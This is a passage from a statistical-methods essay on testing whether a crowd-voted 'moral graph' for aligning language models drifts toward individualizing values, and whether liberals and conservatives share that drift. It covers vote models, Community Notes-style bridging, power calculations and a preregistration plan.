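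The researcher could also divide people by their position on the issue itself. Stray and colleagues did this because people's opinions aren't always consistently liberal or conservative. In their data, many people took a liberal position on one issue and a conservative position on another, and views on labor unions and the death penalty were only loosely connected to the main liberal–conservative divide. For the trial's abortion scenario, the researcher could compare people who think abortion should be legal in most cases with people who don't. This comparison would show whether people who disagree about abortion agree about wisdom, but it wouldn't work for the homework scenario, which has no obvious political sides.

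The main model should not control for raters' own foundation scores, even if they predict ratings well. If conservatives are less impressed by moves away from loyalty because they value loyalty more, holding that value constant removes the difference the researcher set out to measure. Jansson and Strimling found that people's values were a better predictor than their political affiliation of which arguments moved them, and the same may be true of upgrade stories.

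Suppose that raters who put little weight on binding values have a drift of 1.1 and those who put a lot of weight on them have a drift of 0.1, whatever their politics. If 90% of liberals and 20% of conservatives belong to the first group, the average drift is 1.0 among liberals and 0.3 among conservatives. Once the model adjusts for how foundation scores affect the drift, the difference between the sides disappears, because a liberal and a conservative with the same moral priorities would vote alike. The two sides still disagree on average, since most liberals and conservatives don't have the same priorities.

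The adjusted model is still worth reporting second because it helps explain a difference between liberal and conservative raters. If the difference remained after adjustment, something other than the weight people give to loyalty, authority and purity would have to explain it, such as distrust of stories that sound like a therapist wrote them.

The safest approach is to collect ideology and foundation scores in a separate survey a week or two before the trial. People who have just declared themselves conservative may vote more like conservatives, and people who have just read three stories about compassion may rate care higher.

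### Giving each side equal weight

A single drift estimated for all raters depends on the share who are liberal. If the drift is 0.97 among liberals and 0.14 among conservatives, the overall drift would be roughly 0.64 in a sample that is 60% liberal and roughly 0.80 in one that is 80% liberal, even though each group judges the same way in both samples. If the researcher weights the two groups equally, the overall drift is 0.56 in both.

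The model gives this figure directly if R is −½ for liberals and +½ for conservatives. Then b is the average of the two drifts, and d is still the difference between them.

The weights given to liberal and conservative raters can change which option wins. In the study by Stray and colleagues, liberals gave the default answers of OpenAI's GPT 5.4 an average approval of 0.72, compared with 0.69 for answers that presented both sides. Conservatives gave the default answers 0.60 and the two-sided answers 0.68. With equal weights, the two-sided answers win by 0.685 to 0.66. The default answers would win if more than about 73% of the raters were liberal.

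Samples that lopsided are not unusual in research on language models. According to the extended version of the study by Ali and colleagues (2025), only 208 of its 1,095 participants called themselves conservative or rather conservative. Weighting liberals and conservatives equally corrects for the imbalance, but it can't make a small group's estimate precise, or make the conservatives who take online surveys typical of those who don't.

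Equal weighting is a choice about fairness as well as statistics. Stray and colleagues treat the two sides of an issue equally because they want an information source that both will trust, though they accept that in some cases weights might reflect how many people hold each view. Population shares could be reasonable for a moral graph meant to represent the American public. Equal weights make more sense for testing whether a drift comes from one side, since the larger side shouldn't determine the result just by being larger. The average should also appear beside the two separate drifts, because it can hide a reversal on one side when the drift on the other is strong.

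### Evidence that raters' politics affects language models

Researchers have found that liberals and conservatives give different feedback on chatbot answers, and some have tested what happens when a model learns from that feedback. Ali and colleagues had each participant read five answers to prompts about gender and rate them on five qualities, such as toxicity and helpfulness. Using a statistical model with random effects for participant and context, they found that conservatives rated the answers about 27% higher than liberals did on emotional awareness and about 28% higher on sensitivity.

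These differences correspond to c in the model of votes, not d, because they describe how generously each side rated answers overall. They don't show whether conservatives and liberals preferred different kinds of answer. Yes-saying is unlikely to explain the differences, because it should have raised conservatives' ratings on all five qualities, and there was no significant political difference on the other three.

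Ali and colleagues then trained separate copies of seven models on liberal and conservative ratings, using equal numbers of each. The copies trained on liberal ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservative ratings, with no detectable difference in toxicity. However, another language model, GPT-4o-mini, did the scoring. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but if it scores emotional awareness more as liberals would, it would favour the copies trained on their ratings.

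A second experiment used a much stronger political contrast. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, trained one copy of a model on simulated feedback from a 90% Democratic audience and another on feedback from a 90% Republican one. They asked both copies 160 new survey questions on which the parties differ widely. The copies chose different answers to 41% of the questions for the smallest of three models, 21% for the largest and 12% for the third. Some of these differences could come from random variation in training, because the researchers didn't compare two copies trained on the same audience. But in all five runs of every model, the copy with the Democratic audience gave answers that were, on average, more popular with Democrats.

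Mixing the audiences nearly eliminated the effect. In a smaller test with a single run for each mixture, the copies disagreed on 32% of questions when each learned only from its own audience and on 4% when both learned from the general population. Törnberg and colleagues point out that pooling is still political, because someone has to decide whose preferences define the shared target.

Liberals and conservatives may also choose different AI systems. In an earlier experiment that Törnberg and colleagues describe, 1,884 Americans chose between AI systems to help them answer questions. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when accurate answers earned them money. If each company built a moral graph from its own users, the graphs could favour different values because the users differ politically.

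The training experiment probably exaggerates how cleanly parties divide. Every simulated rater, Democrat or Republican, ranked the answers by how popular they were in the rater's party. Real raters are much less uniform. Ali and colleagues measured agreement about toxicity and found a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.39 among liberals and 0.33 among conservatives.

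## Telling cross-party agreement from a partisan direction

The Meaning Alignment Institute claims that Republicans and Democrats converge on wiser values. It bases this claim on many cases, found by searching the trial's data, in which a Republican had voted for value A and a Democrat for value B, but each judged value C wiser than the one they had voted for.

The search result is weaker than the claim. The Republican judged a move from A to C and the Democrat a move from B to C, so neither had to compare C with the other person's value. The search also doesn't use foundation codes, so C could be either a binding value or an individualizing one.

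Some of these cases will arise by chance. Suppose three Republicans judge the move from A to C, three Democrats judge the move from B to C, and all six decide by tossing a coin. The search counts this as convergence if at least one person from each party says yes, which will happen 77% of the time. If 20 cards were in C's position, coin tosses would produce about 15 cases of convergence. Adding raters makes chance convergence more likely. Even if each Republican has only a 20% chance of accepting a story, at least one in a group of ten will accept it 89% of the time.

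The institute could learn more by also counting the cases in which one person accepted the move to C and the other rejected it. If each person decided by coin toss, these mixed cases would be twice as common as convergence. If convergence were much more than half as common as the mixed cases, that would be evidence of real agreement, but not by itself of drift.

### What the agreement screen hides

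Published edges can't reveal opposition between the parties, because the institute has already selected them for agreement. An invented set of 40 candidate pairs shows the problem. Ten liberals and ten conservatives judge each pair, and the researcher drops any pair on which a substantial minority disagrees about the direction:

| | Liberals favouring the individualizing card | Conservatives favouring it | Outcome |
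|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pairs | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | Kept, 18 votes to 2 |
| 20 pairs | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | Dropped, 10 votes to 10 |

Across all 40 pairs, conservatives favour the individualizing card exactly half the time, so they show no drift. On the 20 pairs that remain in the finished graph, they favour it 90% of the time. Anyone who saw only that graph would conclude that both sides drifted strongly.

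The screen can also pass a pair that every rater from one side rejects. If 18 liberals agree with the arrow's direction and 2 conservatives think it points the wrong way, the agreement rate is still 90%, so the pair will probably become an edge.

Disagreement about direction eliminated only two pairs in the 2023 trial, so excluding such pairs can't have hidden much opposition. But the trial collected so few judgements that many pairs had too few votes from each party for opposition to show up.

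The screen is there because the Meaning Alignment Institute designed its method for questions with a win-win answer and warned against using it to decide which group should win and which should lose. If people started defending their group's interests, the institute expected the two groups' arrows to point in opposite directions, creating cycles. It proposed removing the arrows involved and erasing the related votes.

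Klingefjord and colleagues also decided against *bridging*, which favours values supported by people who usually disagree, because they thought it would lose moral learning, as averaging would. Where a conflict can't be resolved, their graph gives no recommendation and the AI model chooses at its own discretion.

These choices assume too much for a test of drift, though they are reasonable for a chatbot that has to serve both parties. A conservative may sincerely think that someone who moves from loyalty to fairness has become less wise, with no group interest at stake. Discarding that conservative's vote as a sign of a power struggle would remove the evidence that the drift is partisan. The test therefore needs every vote on every candidate pair, including pairs that never became edges.

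### Three rules for comparing the two sides

A model of individual votes estimates each side's drift in log-odds and the standard error of that drift, which is roughly how far chance typically moves the estimate. Dividing the drift by its standard error gives a *z-score*. The researcher then needs one rule to show that both sides drift toward individualizing values, another to show that they drift in opposite directions, and a third to show that they drift equally strongly.

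The *intersection–union test* supports a shared drift only if each side's drift is significantly above zero on its own, which means a z-score above 1.645 for a one-sided test at the 5% level. Running two tests doesn't require a stricter threshold for either. If conservatives have no drift, their z-score will exceed 1.645 only 5% of the time, so the researcher will wrongly announce a shared drift at most 5% of the time, however strong the liberal drift is.

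**Opposite directions.** Gail and Simon (1985) developed a test for clinical trials in which a treatment might help some patients and harm others. They distinguished this *crossover* from the less worrying case in which the treatment works in the same direction for everyone but more strongly for some. Their statistic is:

Q = the smaller of (sum of squared z-scores above zero) and (sum of squared z-scores below zero)

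A large Q means strong evidence on both sides of zero. *The FREQ Procedure*, a manual for the statistics program SAS, gives a formula for the p-value with any number of groups. With two groups, the p-value is half the probability that a chi-square variable with one degree of freedom exceeds Q. The 5% critical value is therefore 2.71 rather than the usual chi-square value of 3.84. Since 2.71 is the square of 1.645, one group's z-score must be above 1.645 and the other's below −1.645 for Q to exceed 2.71. With moderates as a third group, the critical value rises to 4.23.

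The calculation needs only the estimates and their standard errors, which are the two inputs to the function Held documents in *gailSimon*. A researcher could therefore run it on the results from any of the vote models.

To show that the two sides' drifts are equally strong, a researcher needs an *equivalence test*. A non-significant difference isn't enough, since a small study will rarely find a significant one. The researcher first decides on a margin, the largest difference that is too small to matter. A margin of 0.3 in log-odds, for example, allows one side's odds of favouring the individualizing card to be up to 1.35 times the other's. The researcher can then call the drifts equally strong only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) lies entirely between −0.3 and 0.3.

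#### Applying the rules

Suppose liberals have a drift of 1.2 with a standard error of 0.3, so their z-score is 4.0. The conservative standard error is 0.2, and the table shows three possible conservative drifts. All the figures are invented.

| Conservative drift | z-score | Conclusion | Equally weighted average | p-value of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | Shared drift | 0.85 | below 0.001 |
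| −0.1 | −0.5 | Nothing established about conservatives | 0.55 | 0.002 |
| −0.6 | −3.0 | Opposite directions | 0.30 | 0.10 |

With a conservative drift of 0.5, both z-scores exceed 1.645, so the drift is shared. The difference between the sides is 0.7, with a standard error of 0.36 and a p-value of 0.052. Although this difference is not significant at the 5% level, that doesn't show the drifts are equal. The 90% interval runs from 0.11 to 1.29, so the liberal odds could be more than three times the conservative ones. To pass the equivalence test, the estimates would have to be closer together and much more precise, such as 0.9 and 0.8 with standard errors of 0.08.

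With a conservative drift of −0.1, the average drift is clearly significant, but only because of the liberals. The 95% interval for conservatives runs from −0.49 to 0.29, so they could have a modest drift in either direction. The researcher also can't conclude that their drift is close to zero, because the 90% interval reaches −0.43, beyond the margin of 0.3. The drift is stronger among liberals (by 1.3, p < 0.001), but that is compatible with both a weak shared drift and a partisan direction.

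With a conservative drift of −0.6, the squared z-scores are 16 on the positive side and 9 on the negative side. Q is the smaller of the two, 9, which is far above the critical value of 2.71. The average drift is no longer significant, so someone who looked only at the average would see little sign of drift, even though the two sides strongly disagree about the graph.

A researcher who plans to report whichever directional test succeeds should use a stricter threshold. If liberals drift strongly and conservatives don't drift at all, chance will produce a false shared drift 5% of the time and a false opposition another 5%. Raising both thresholds to 1.96 (a critical value of 3.84 for Q) lowers the combined rate from 10% to 5%. The conclusions in the table would stay the same.

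The calculations for the difference and the average assume that the two estimates are independent. They won't be if liberals and conservatives judge the same stories, because an unusually persuasive story will affect both estimates. The standard errors of the difference and the average should therefore come from the fitted model.

### Separating general approval from partisan approval

The decision rules compare one number per side, but a researcher may also want to know which stories divide the parties. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, offers a model for this. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, named after an earlier version of the system, predict each rating as:

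rating = μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note)

Here μ is the overall tendency to rate notes as helpful, i(rater) is the rater's leniency, and i(note) is the note's general approval. The two f terms are the rater's and the note's positions on a line of viewpoints. Their product is positive when the positions are on the same side of zero and negative when they are on opposite sides, so it captures the part of a rating that depends on whether their viewpoints align.

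Suppose 80% of raters have a viewpoint of +1, the rest have −1, and all are equally lenient. Note A gets approval from 90% of the larger group and 10% of the smaller one, while Note B gets 70% from both. Note A wins a simple vote by 74% to 70%. In the model, the general part of the rating (μ plus the note's own term) is 0.5 for Note A and 0.7 for Note B, and the note's viewpoint is 0.4 for Note A and 0 for Note B. Note B wins under Community Notes, which uses the general part.

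The software fits the model by minimising the prediction errors plus a penalty on large terms. Wojcik and colleagues made the penalty five times as heavy on the general terms as on the viewpoints. The model therefore attributes as much of each rating as it can to viewpoint, and a note gets a high general score only if raters with different viewpoints like it. In the original system, a note needed a general score of at least 0.40 to appear publicly.

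To check whether this worked, Wojcik and colleagues surveyed Twitter users who weren't contributors. Democrats found the notes chosen by the model about 3 percentage points more helpful than notes chosen by simpler methods, and Republicans found them about 10 points more helpful. This is good evidence that the model selected notes with broader appeal.

#### Adapting the model to upgrade stories

A moral graph researcher can record the raters' politics instead of inferring them from votes. With p set to −½ for liberals and +½ for conservatives, the model becomes:

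log-odds of "yes, wiser" = m + u + g + p × h

Here m is the overall tendency to say yes, u is the rater's own leniency, g is the story's general approval, and h is how much more conservatives approve of the story than liberals do. The researcher then tests whether g and h depend on S, the story's shift toward individualizing values:

g = b × S + error

h = c + d × S + error

As in the model of single votes with this coding, b is the average of the two drifts and d is the conservative drift minus the liberal drift, so the liberal drift is b − d/2 and the conservative drift is b + d/2. If the liberal drift is 1.2 and the conservative drift is 0.5, b is 0.85 and d is −0.7. Both sides drift toward individualizing values only if b is greater than half the size of d. If the liberal drift is 1.2 and the conservative drift is −0.1, b is 0.55, which is less than half the size of d (0.65). General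 approval then still rises with S, but conservatives drift slightly the other way.

The separate scores are useful because a story can be partisan for reasons unrelated to its foundations. A story about abortion, for example, might have a large h even if both cards are about care. The researcher could also use the scores to check whether a few unusual stories account for most of d. Fitting all three equations together is best because a story with few votes will have unreliable values of g and h, which a separate regression could treat as exact.

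#### Why three votes per rater are too few

The trial has too few ratings per person for the researcher to infer viewpoints from the votes, as Community Notes does, and look for divides that party labels miss. Wojcik and colleagues excluded anyone with fewer than 10 ratings, a cutoff that would exclude every rater in the trial. The raters they kept had a median of 22 ratings each.

The model would have to estimate both a person's leniency and their viewpoint from three yes-or-no answers, which have only eight possible combinations. Someone who accepts all three stories may be lenient or may have seen three stories that suited their politics.

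The resulting error would also overstate cross-party agreement. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, explain that the penalty pulls a new rater's estimated viewpoint toward zero, so the model treats the rater as neutral until it has enough ratings. If it treated nearly everyone in a moral graph as neutral, it would find no divide, and its measure of general approval would be little more than an ordinary average of the ratings. Partisan stories could then look like ones that both sides accept.

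Goyal and colleagues also warn that the sign of the viewpoint score is arbitrary. Reversing the sign for every rater and note leaves every prediction unchanged, so a positive score doesn't identify a party. Even with plenty of votes, the researcher would need a record of raters' politics to interpret the result.

### Criticisms of bridging methods

One dispute is whether people disagree along a single dimension. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted the basic Community Notes model to 212.9 million ratings and found two separate divides. One is between left and right, and they interpret the other as trust in institutions such as public health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided raters politically, X published 71.5% of those that were also neutral on the second divide, but 11.7% of those furthest from neutral.

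Those unpublished notes had low general approval in both the one-line and two-line versions, so the single line may not be why they went unpublished, and some may simply be less helpful. However, the one-line model doesn't show that the score was low because people at one end of the second divide supported the note and people at the other end didn't.

The same could happen with a moral graph, where a story about outgrowing religious duty might divide religious from secular raters within both parties. If liberals and conservatives each accepted the story 55% of the time, the partisan part would be zero and the story would look mildly popular with everyone. A researcher could add a second trait to the model that is already known rather than inferred from votes, such as how often raters attend religious services.

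Goyal and colleagues are more sceptical about adding dimensions. They point out that one dimension explains over 83% of the variation in votes in the US Congress, and that extra dimensions may absorb noise when each person has rated only a tiny share of the notes. In the first Community Notes data, a second dimension reduced prediction error only from 0.076 to 0.073. For Community Notes today, Andreou and Sirivianos have the stronger case, because their second dimension improved predictions of ratings the model hadn't seen. Goyal and colleagues' argument applies much better to a moral graph with 1,500 votes.

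Other critics doubt that bridging finds the helpful notes even when there is only one divide. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's code on simulated ratings, where they knew how helpful each note was. When every rater judged every note and nobody was polarised, the algorithm published all but 1.3% of the helpful notes. When ratings were as sparse and uneven as on X, it consistently failed to publish more than 40% of them, and more than 80% when raters varied widely in leniency.

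Errors also increased when raters mostly judged notes from their own side, and decreased when they mostly judged notes from the other side. The trial's data may have a similar problem, since raters there saw stories close to their own values. Assigning stories at random would help with this too.

Truong and colleagues also found that a minority can block a note. In their simulation, no helpful notes appeared once about 12% of raters consistently marked down the notes they considered helpful. The institute's agreement screen gives a minority a similar veto over edges. Paid participants have little reason to use that veto, but they might if a moral graph controlled a popular chatbot.

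Goyal and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose judgements track a note's estimated quality after the model removes the effect of ideology. Their method reached the same accuracy with 26% to 40% fewer ratings. Using it in a test of drift would be risky, because if religious raters disagreed with everyone else for reasons that a left–right scale didn't capture, the model could treat their votes as noise and give them less weight.

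Bridging may also change the people it measures. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), contributors and notes became less ideologically divided after the system adopted bridging in March 2022, while leniency and note quality stayed the same. Contributors may have learned to write for both sides, or different people may have joined. A before-and-after comparison can't easily separate these explanations. To be safe, researchers shouldn't tell raters that an edge requires approval from both parties.

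Meta has its own version of the method, which similarly requires people who have disagreed in the past to agree that a note is helpful, according to *Community Notes*, its explanation for users. X has added separate models for particular topics and groups, though each still places viewpoints on a single line, as Andreou and Sirivianos describe. In November 2025, X announced a pilot of a new way to combine note scores. *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025), a submission to the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, connects the pilot to complaints that notes appeared too slowly.

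Requiring agreement leaves many notes unpublished. Truong and colleagues report that the share of notes X rated helpful fell from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025. Andreou and Sirivianos also cite a study of 13 countries in which polarising posts around elections too rarely received notes. A moral graph that kept only cross-party edges would probably, similarly, have the fewest recommendations on the questions that divide people most.

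### What agreement between the parties leaves open

If a test with random assignment and enough votes found a clear drift among both liberals and conservatives, that would rule out a drift limited to one side. But both sides might still have drifted for a shared reason other than having learned something.

One possible reason for the agreement is that American liberals and conservatives share a national culture. Both grew up with stories about people who find their own path and question what they were taught, so an upgrade story in which someone outgrows obedience would be familiar to both. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that their method might work differently in countries with very different cultures, such as Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates. The similar trends in public opinion in many other countries suggest that such a drift need not be uniquely American, though those trends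 concern issues rather than values.

Researchers could give the same pairs to raters in several countries and have local writers produce stories in both directions. If Nigerian raters saw a gain in wisdom when someone moved from personal choice to family duty, and Americans of both parties saw a loss, the American agreement would look like a shared custom. The researchers would still have to work out whether one group had noticed something the other had missed. A drift found in all the countries would be harder to explain by national culture.

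The other possibility is that one side defers to the other, or to the majority. In the survey Klingefjord and colleagues describe, participants saw their own value beside one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and 89% agreed that their value had ended up in a fair position. The paper also reports this result as 89% of participants who had articulated a "less wise" value endorsing the winning value ahead of their own. That would be impressive evidence of agreement, but it doesn't match the question described.

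Someone can think a result is fair without thinking it is right, as people often do when their candidate loses an election. Participants also answered knowing how others had voted, so some may have deferred to the crowd. The 89% isn't broken down by party, so it can't show whether conservatives deferred more than liberals.

An experiment could measure deference directly. Half the raters, chosen at random from each party, would judge a pair without knowing how others voted. The other half would first learn that most participants had judged the individualizing card wiser. Suppose that conservatives accept the story 52% of the time without this information and 74% with it, while liberals go from 75% to 79% (again, invented numbers). The clear majority among conservatives would then depend on knowing what most people thought. A further group should hear that most participants had judged the binding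 card wiser, to check whether conservatives follow any majority or only one that favours care and fairness.

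## How much data the tests need

A trial the size of the 2023 one could detect only a strong drift. The 2023 trial's 500 participants judged at most 1,500 stories, or about 21 for each of the 71 pairs with enough votes to consider. Many of those pairs probably don't join a binding card to an individualizing one. If 15 of them do, for example, the researcher has about 300 relevant votes, but the number of pairs matters more for detecting drift than the number of votes.

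### Why more raters barely help

The drift varies from pair to pair, because some cards are better than others whatever their foundation. Let s be the standard deviation of that variation in log-odds, K the number of pairs and m the number of votes on each. If half the stories for each pair run in each direction and raters accept about half of them, then:

standard error of the drift = √((s² + 4/m) / K)

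The 4/m term is noise from individual votes, and it shrinks as each pair gets more votes. The s² term stays the same, so if s is 1, the standard error for 15 pairs can't fall below 1/√15, or about 0.26, however many people vote.

Researchers usually want 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the drift is real. This requires a true drift about 2.8 standard errors from zero. The usual significance threshold is 1.96 standard errors, and the true drift must be another 0.84 beyond it for the estimate to pass the threshold four times out of five. With 15 pairs, the smallest drift that meets this standard is 0.72, which means raters favour the individualizing card by about 2 to 1. With 60 pairs, it is 0.36, or about 1.4 to 1.

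Asking another thousand people about the same 15 pairs would show more precisely how Americans judge those pairs. It wouldn't show how they'd judge other pairs of binding and individualizing cards, and a claim about drift covers those too. The formula gives these figures when s is 1:

| Pairs | Votes per pair | Total votes | Smallest drift found with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 20 | 300 | 0.79 |
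| 15 | 100 | 1,500 | 0.74 |
| 60 | 5 | 300 | 0.48 |
| 60 | 20 | 1,200 | 0.40 |

Collecting five times as many votes on the same pairs lowers the figure by only 0.05, while spreading the original 300 votes over 60 pairs lowers it by 0.31.

These figures are optimistic for two reasons. First, the researcher has to estimate s from the data, which raises the floor on detectable drift with 15 pairs from 0.72 to about 0.78. Second, pairs that share a card tend to give similar results. If three popular cards each appeared in five of the 15 pairs and accounted for half the variation, the standard error couldn't fall below 0.45, and the smallest detectable drift would be about 1.25.

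Someone with only the published edges would do even worse, because an edge shows which card won but not by how much. With a true drift of 0.72 and s equal to 1, about 76% of pairs would lean toward the individualizing card. A sign test on 15 edges needs at least 12 in the same direction for a significant result, which would happen about half the time.

### Comparing the parties on the same pairs

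The difference between liberals and conservatives can be easier to estimate than the drift itself. If both sides judge the same pairs, an unusually attractive care card raises both drifts and drops out when the researcher subtracts one from the other. How much drops out depends on r, the correlation across pairs between the liberal and conservative drifts. With m votes from each side on every pair:

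standard error of the difference = √((2s²(1 − r) + 8/m) / K)

For 15 pairs and s equal to 1, the smallest difference found with 80% power is:

| Correlation between the sides | 10 votes per side on each pair | 100 votes per side on each pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 1.21 | 1.04 |

When the two sides mostly agree about which pairs are gains in wisdom, extra raters help a lot. If the two sides' judgments are uncorrelated, having both judge the same 15 pairs is no better than giving each side its own 15. If the correlation is negative, because liberals are most convinced by the stories that convince conservatives least, using the same pairs makes the difference between the sides harder to estimate.

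The advantage also disappears if the two sides see different stories, as they may often have done in the trial.

Judging the same pairs doesn't help to establish a shared drift, which requires the conservative drift to be above zero in its own right. Moral argument theory gives reason to expect a small one. Suppose it's 0.3, so that conservatives favour the individualizing card by 1.35 to 1. With 15 pairs and ten conservative votes on each, the chance of finding it is about 16%. Turning the first formula around gives the number of pairs needed for 80% power:

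K = (s² + 4/m) × (2.8 / drift)²

The researcher needs 122 pairs of cards. If ten liberals and ten conservatives vote on each pair, that makes 2,440 votes, or 814 raters judging three stories each. This is only about 1.6 times as many votes as the trial collected, but every vote has to be on a crossing pair. If no card appears twice, the researcher also needs 244 cards, nearly three times as many as the trial produced.

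Online experiments of this kind are practical. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) showed 2,159 people two dilemmas each, drawn at random from 135, and split the participants among four conditions, so each dilemma had only about eight judgements per condition. Participants received £1.95 for a task that took a median of 14 minutes. At that rate, 814 raters would cost about £1,600, before platform fees and the cost of writing and coding the cards.

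### What data exist

The Meaning Alignment Institute released a visual explorer of the 2023 graph, open data about participants and their contributions, and a code repository with an export of the graph and a description of its fields. OpenAI (2023) also set up a repository for the ten teams it funded, which includes a folder for this project.

The institute could link votes to party, since its search for convergence between Republicans and Democrats depended on that. It doesn't say in its announcement whether the public export includes each voter's party. A researcher should check that first. Without party data, a researcher could still test for overall drift, but would need the institute to supply the missing field to compare the two sides.

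Even a trial this small would be useful as a pilot, because its votes could give a first estimate of s, which the calculations above assume. If s were 0.5, the floor for 15 pairs would fall to 0.36, and if it were 2, the floor would rise to 1.45.

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a later moral graph based on human votes or run a drift test on the first one. The institute had planned a graph with 100 cases and participants from around the world, at a cost of $50,000 for recruitment and computing. In their 2024 paper, Klingefjord and colleagues wrote that they were already training a model on "a new, larger moral graph".

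The follow-up seems to have used synthetic data instead. In the funding proposal *Wise AI*, Klingefjord described generating data according to the Meaning Alignment Institute's theory of moral learning and hiring crowd workers to evaluate the resulting model. He also warned that a moral graph might have to be bigger than the team expected to improve on existing methods. The institute's undated project list, *Research Applications*, includes a "large-scale synthetic moral graph" in progress and an unfunded proposal for a graph about housing policy in San Francisco.

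In 2024 the Meaning Alignment Institute released *WiseLLama-8B*, a small language model trained on synthetic conversations about values. Its description doesn't mention human votes on upgrades. More recent posts in the institute's newsletter are about economic institutions and the character of AI models.

A synthetic graph can't show whether liberals and conservatives agree, since neither group voted. It could still help test the procedural explanation of drift, because a model generates all of its arrows without raters. If most arrows ran from binding to individualizing cards, that would show that the model itself leans that way.

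### A plan to register in advance

Preregistration would be less convincing for the 2023 trial because its graph has been public since it came out. That trial is better used to prepare for the test. Coders can train on its cards, and the researcher can estimate s from its votes before collecting new votes for the test.

Three liberal and three conservative coders label the new cards without seeing any votes. They use separate codes for care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority, purity, liberty and "none of these". The main analysis counts proportionality, but not liberty, as individualizing. If Krippendorff's alpha for the division into binding, individualizing and neither is below 0.67, the coders revise the instructions and start again before anyone votes.

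The researcher randomly draws crossing pairs within each scenario and randomly assigns each rater three stories, which can run in either direction. Raters report their ideology on a seven-point scale a week or two before rating the stories. The plan specifies the number of raters and how to treat "not sure" answers. It also excludes anyone who fails more than one of three attention checks, the rule used in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*.

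Liberals and conservatives should take part on the same days. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), many funded teams found that public opinion changed often, even from one day to the next. If most conservatives voted a week after most liberals, the effect of a news story could look like a difference between the two groups.

The main statistic is the equally weighted average of the liberal and conservative drifts, estimated from all votes on all candidate pairs. To calculate the p-value, the researcher swaps the binding and individualizing codes within randomly chosen pairs, recalculates the average drift, and repeats this 9,999 times. Shuffling the codes freely would give both cards in many crossing pairs the same code. Pairs that share a card have to be swapped together. With 122 separate pairs and 20 votes on each, this design could detect an average drift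 of about 0.28.

The parties count as sharing a drift if both their z-scores are above 1.96, and as drifting in opposite directions if one is above 1.96 and the other is below −1.96. Any other result is inconclusive.

**Foundations and contexts.** Checking whether the drift comes from one foundation or one context means testing five foundations in three contexts, or 15 tests. If the tests were independent and there were no drift, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 54%. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives and misses fewer real effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/15, the next smallest with 0.05/14 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

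Suppose tests of the five foundations give p-values of 0.004, 0.011, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.200. Holm's thresholds start at 0.010, 0.0125 and 0.0167, so the first two results pass and the third fails. Bonferroni's threshold is 0.010 for every test, so only the first would pass. The main test comes before these five and keeps the full 5% threshold because the researcher named it in advance.

The foundation tests will still be weak. If the 122 pairs divide evenly among loyalty, authority and purity, each foundation has about 41. At the strictest of Holm's five thresholds, the smallest drift detectable with 41 pairs is about 0.59, twice the smallest drift detectable in the main test. Splitting each foundation's pairs by context would leave 13 or 14 in each group, so the plan should describe the context results as exploratory.

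Finally, the plan states what would count against each explanation:

| Explanation | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Both parties recognise the same moral learning | The 90% interval for the conservative drift lies entirely below 0.3 |
| Raters use their own side's picture of wisdom | The conservative drift is above zero, with a z-score over 1.96 |
| The procedure produces the drift | The average drift stays above zero when people write the stories and the cards keep close to participants' opening words |

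The 0.3 in the first row is a judgement about the smallest drift worth calling shared learning. If conservatives' true drift is zero, 122 pairs give an 88% chance of meeting that criterion. Counting a conservative drift of 0.15 as shared learning would require about four times as many pairs.

To check whether any drift among conservatives is sincere, the plan should also include the question of which value raters would want a close friend to live by, and a prediction of how conservatives will answer it.

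For the third row, human writers from both parties could write the stories for half of the pairs, using cards that stay close to participants' first messages. A drift of about 0.39 would be detectable in that half. If the drift estimated from the human-written stories were smaller and not significant, the researcher would still need to test the difference between the two halves before concluding that the model had caused the drift in the other half.
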